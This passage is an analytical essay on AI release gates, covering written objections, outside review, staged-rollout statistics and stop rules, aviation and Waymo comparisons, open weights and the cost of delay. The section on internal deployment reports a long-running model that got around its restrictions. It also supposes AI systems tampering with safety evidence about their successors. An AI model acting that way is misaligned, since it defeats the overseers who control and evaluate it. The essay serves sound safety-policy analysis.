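A useful written objection describes what the expert saw and what test result would change their mind. Whoever decides on the launch then either orders that test or explains why the launch can go ahead without it. For the GPT-4o update, an objection might have read: "The update praises bad plans. Compare its responses with the current model's on 200 of them." Without the second sentence, the decision-maker would have only the expert's impression to weigh against favorable test results.

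Outside review needs to come before the release decision. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But they get the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so a model could be in use before they finish. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews completed before the board's own review.

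Evaluators who work inside the company can start earlier. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. This could shorten the wait before release, although evaluators who spend a year in the same office as a launch team may come to share its outlook.

Written objections and tests of the final combination probably offer the most benefit for the effort, since they take days at most and would have directly addressed the GPT-4o failure. The evidence for all eight practices comes from past failures, so it can't show how many good releases each practice would have delayed.

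### What Waymo and aviation do

Waymo reviews each new release of its driving software against criteria that cover nuisances as well as serious dangers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, sets out twelve such criteria, including collision-avoidance tests, predicted crash rate, behavior around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity, and the risk of the car getting stuck and blocking traffic.

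Cars that block intersections and chatbots that flatter users rarely kill anyone, but they harm many people. If OpenAI had used a list this broad in April 2025, it might have included sycophancy. The paper doesn't give Waymo's numerical limits, however, so outsiders know what the company checks but not how good a result has to be. The criteria also don't catch everything. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

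Labs can copy only part of Waymo's method, because harm from a chatbot is harder to measure than harm from a car. Waymo can count collisions per million miles and compare its rate with that of human drivers. Chatbots have no agreed unit of harm and no obvious equivalent of the average driver. Labs can make their list as broad as Waymo's, but they will have to set many of the limits by judgment.

Airlines use safety management systems, which the NTSB also recommended to Uber. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, divides such a system into four parts: a safety policy with an accountable executive, a way to assess risks before making changes, continuous checks that precautions work, and training that keeps staff informed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required airlines to have these systems since 2018 and extended the rule to certain aircraft manufacturers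 in 2024. Employees can report hazards confidentially, and the airline is supposed to look for patterns in the reports before an accident.

Anthropic employees can anonymously report possible violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board gets an update every quarter. But a tester who thinks a model is too eager to please has no violation to report. An airline would want to hear about a similar problem, such as a warning light that pilots find confusing, even if nobody had broken a rule.

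Aviation's outside review has failed too. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. During development, Boeing greatly increased the power of an automatic system that pushes the plane's nose down. In its 2020 timeline of the certification, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported that key FAA certification engineers said they had not known about the change. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Part of the review therefore applied to a weaker system than the one that flew. Anthropic's staff similarly tested a different build of Claude Code from the one released, though the consequences were far less serious.

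### A rollout example

A hypothetical chatbot answers 100 million messages a day. Its maker has an update with a fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages, the lowest rate OpenAI expects Deployment Simulation to measure. If the company sends 1 percent of one day's messages, or 1 million, to the new version, five answers will have the fault on average. If the faults occur independently, the chance that none occur is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. Releasing the update to everyone would have produced about 500 faulty answers that day.

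This assumes that the company notices every fault. If its monitoring detects only one in ten, it will see an average of 0.5 cases, and the chance of seeing none rises to 61 percent (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61), so the first stage will probably look perfect. By the 3/*n* rule, seeing no cases would rule out only fault rates above about one in 33,000, and a rate at that limit would still produce 3,000 faulty answers a day after a full release.

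To make up for the weak monitoring, the company would need a stage of 10 million messages, in which about 50 people would get a faulty answer. Better monitoring would expose fewer people to faulty answers. If it caught half the faults, the company would have only an 8 percent chance of detecting none in the original stage of 1 million messages.

The company can measure its monitoring by planting 100 known bad answers among the ones the monitoring system checks. If the system flags ten of them, staff can estimate the total number of real bad answers by multiplying the number it flags by about ten. This estimate is reliable only if the planted answers resemble the real faults, which staff can't ensure for faults nobody has discovered.

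A *stop rule* fixes in advance how many cases will halt the rollout. Suppose the company can accept a fault that occurs once in a million messages but not one that occurs once in 200,000. The table gives the chance that a stage of 1 million messages would trigger each rule:

| Stop after | Bad update, all faults detected | Bad update, one in ten detected | Acceptable update, all faults detected |
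|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 99% | 39% | 63% |
| 2 cases | 96% | 9% | 26% |
| 3 cases | 88% | 1% | 8% |

Stopping an update after three cases of a fault catches most bad updates and rarely holds back an acceptable one if monitoring is good, but the rule is almost useless if monitoring is poor. Stopping after one case would hold back most acceptable updates, which makes sense if the fault is advice that could kill someone but not if it is a clumsy joke.

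A stage also has to last long enough for slow faults to appear and for the company to see the results. If reviewers take two days to read the flagged answers and the rollout widens every day, most of the exposure will happen before anyone can apply the stop rule.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A staged rollout is reasonable when the possible harm is small or reversible, such as a bad answer that someone can correct. It's a poor way to learn whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, because the first case could be a catastrophe.

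The first stage would probably not reveal the danger anyway. If one user in ten million would attempt such an attack, a stage of 100,000 randomly chosen users has about a 1 percent chance of including an attacker. Someone who finds a way past the safeguards also has a reason to keep quiet until the full release. A first stage without incidents is therefore almost no evidence about deliberate misuse.

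For these risks, a lab needs evidence before the first stage of release, from tests of what the model can do and from attacks on its safeguards. The lab can also choose the first users instead of drawing them at random, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Even then, it can't directly measure a very small chance of catastrophe and has to argue from indirect evidence.

#### Published weights

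A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behavior. When a company publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The company can't delete those copies, even if it stops offering the download. Google acknowledges that releasing weights can allow people to remove a model's safeguards, but its framework lets it publish them if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

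Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it closely, and businesses that depend on it can't lose it overnight, as Fable 5's users did. A cautious company could offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. It should also test a version that its red team has retrained to remove the safeguards, since attackers will do the same. If that version is too dangerous, publishing the weights is unsafe, however well the original model does in tests.

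Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, but without anyone deciding that the benefits justify it. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

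### When the risk begins inside the company

A gate at public launch is too late if a model can do damage while only employees are using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use, a model that can work alone for very long periods sometimes got around its restrictions, a behavior that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

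The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. A new monitoring system tracks the whole task, because a series of steps can cause harm even if each one looks acceptable. The system can pause the task and prompt the user to check the work.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

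The replay is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because OpenAI published no rates and had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had the same weakness. The pause is still a good example of a staged rollout, because OpenAI had limited the model to a small group, was watching what it did and could withdraw it. It also shows why the first stage should count as a deployment, since the model was already acting on real systems and a policy that applied only to public releases would not have covered it.

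An AI system that a lab uses widely could influence how the lab trains its successors and could tamper with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's policy mentions both risks. This is a major difference from cars, because a prototype on a test track can hit someone but can't write the software for the next prototype or alter its own test results. Labs therefore need gates before public release, at the points where a model would get access to important code, become able to work for days without supervision, or help train another model.

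The labs have only partly adopted release gates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review before internal deployment. But the company's policy allows it up to 30 days to publish its analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Lotz reports that Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that improves future models. Two weeks should be enough to run many tests, but the wait will work as a gate only if the company decides beforehand which results would extend it.

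### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to release gates is that delay also hurts people. A better model might help a doctor recognize a rare disease or a programmer fix a dangerous bug, and nobody will report on the patients who would have benefited from an earlier release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still argues that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

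To justify the delay it causes, a release gate must prevent harm as well as interruptions in service. Suppose a gate delays each of ten releases by a week and prevents one three-week withdrawal, about as long as Fable 5 was offline. Users would wait ten weeks in total to avoid a three-week interruption. The gate is worthwhile only if it also prevents enough harm, so a long delay makes little sense for a minor update that the company can reverse in an hour.

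A lab can often release a riskier model for most uses first and restrict the sensitive ones. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that sent sensitive biology questions to an older model, then relaxed the filter two months later. Biologists had to wait for the better answers, but a lab that can only release everything or nothing will find it much harder to delay a release.

Because of competition, waiting hurts the company more than its users. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors may be less worried. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news. But a short-term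 rise in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a third or fourth pause.

A voluntary delay could increase the overall risk if a less careful rival used the time to take the lead. This is a good reason to apply the same minimum requirements to every lab, as Amodei proposes. A US law would not bind foreign labs, so it would have to leave the leading American companies far enough ahead that they could delay a release without losing their lead. This concern applies less to practices that take little time, because no lab will lose its lead by answering a tester's objection in writing.
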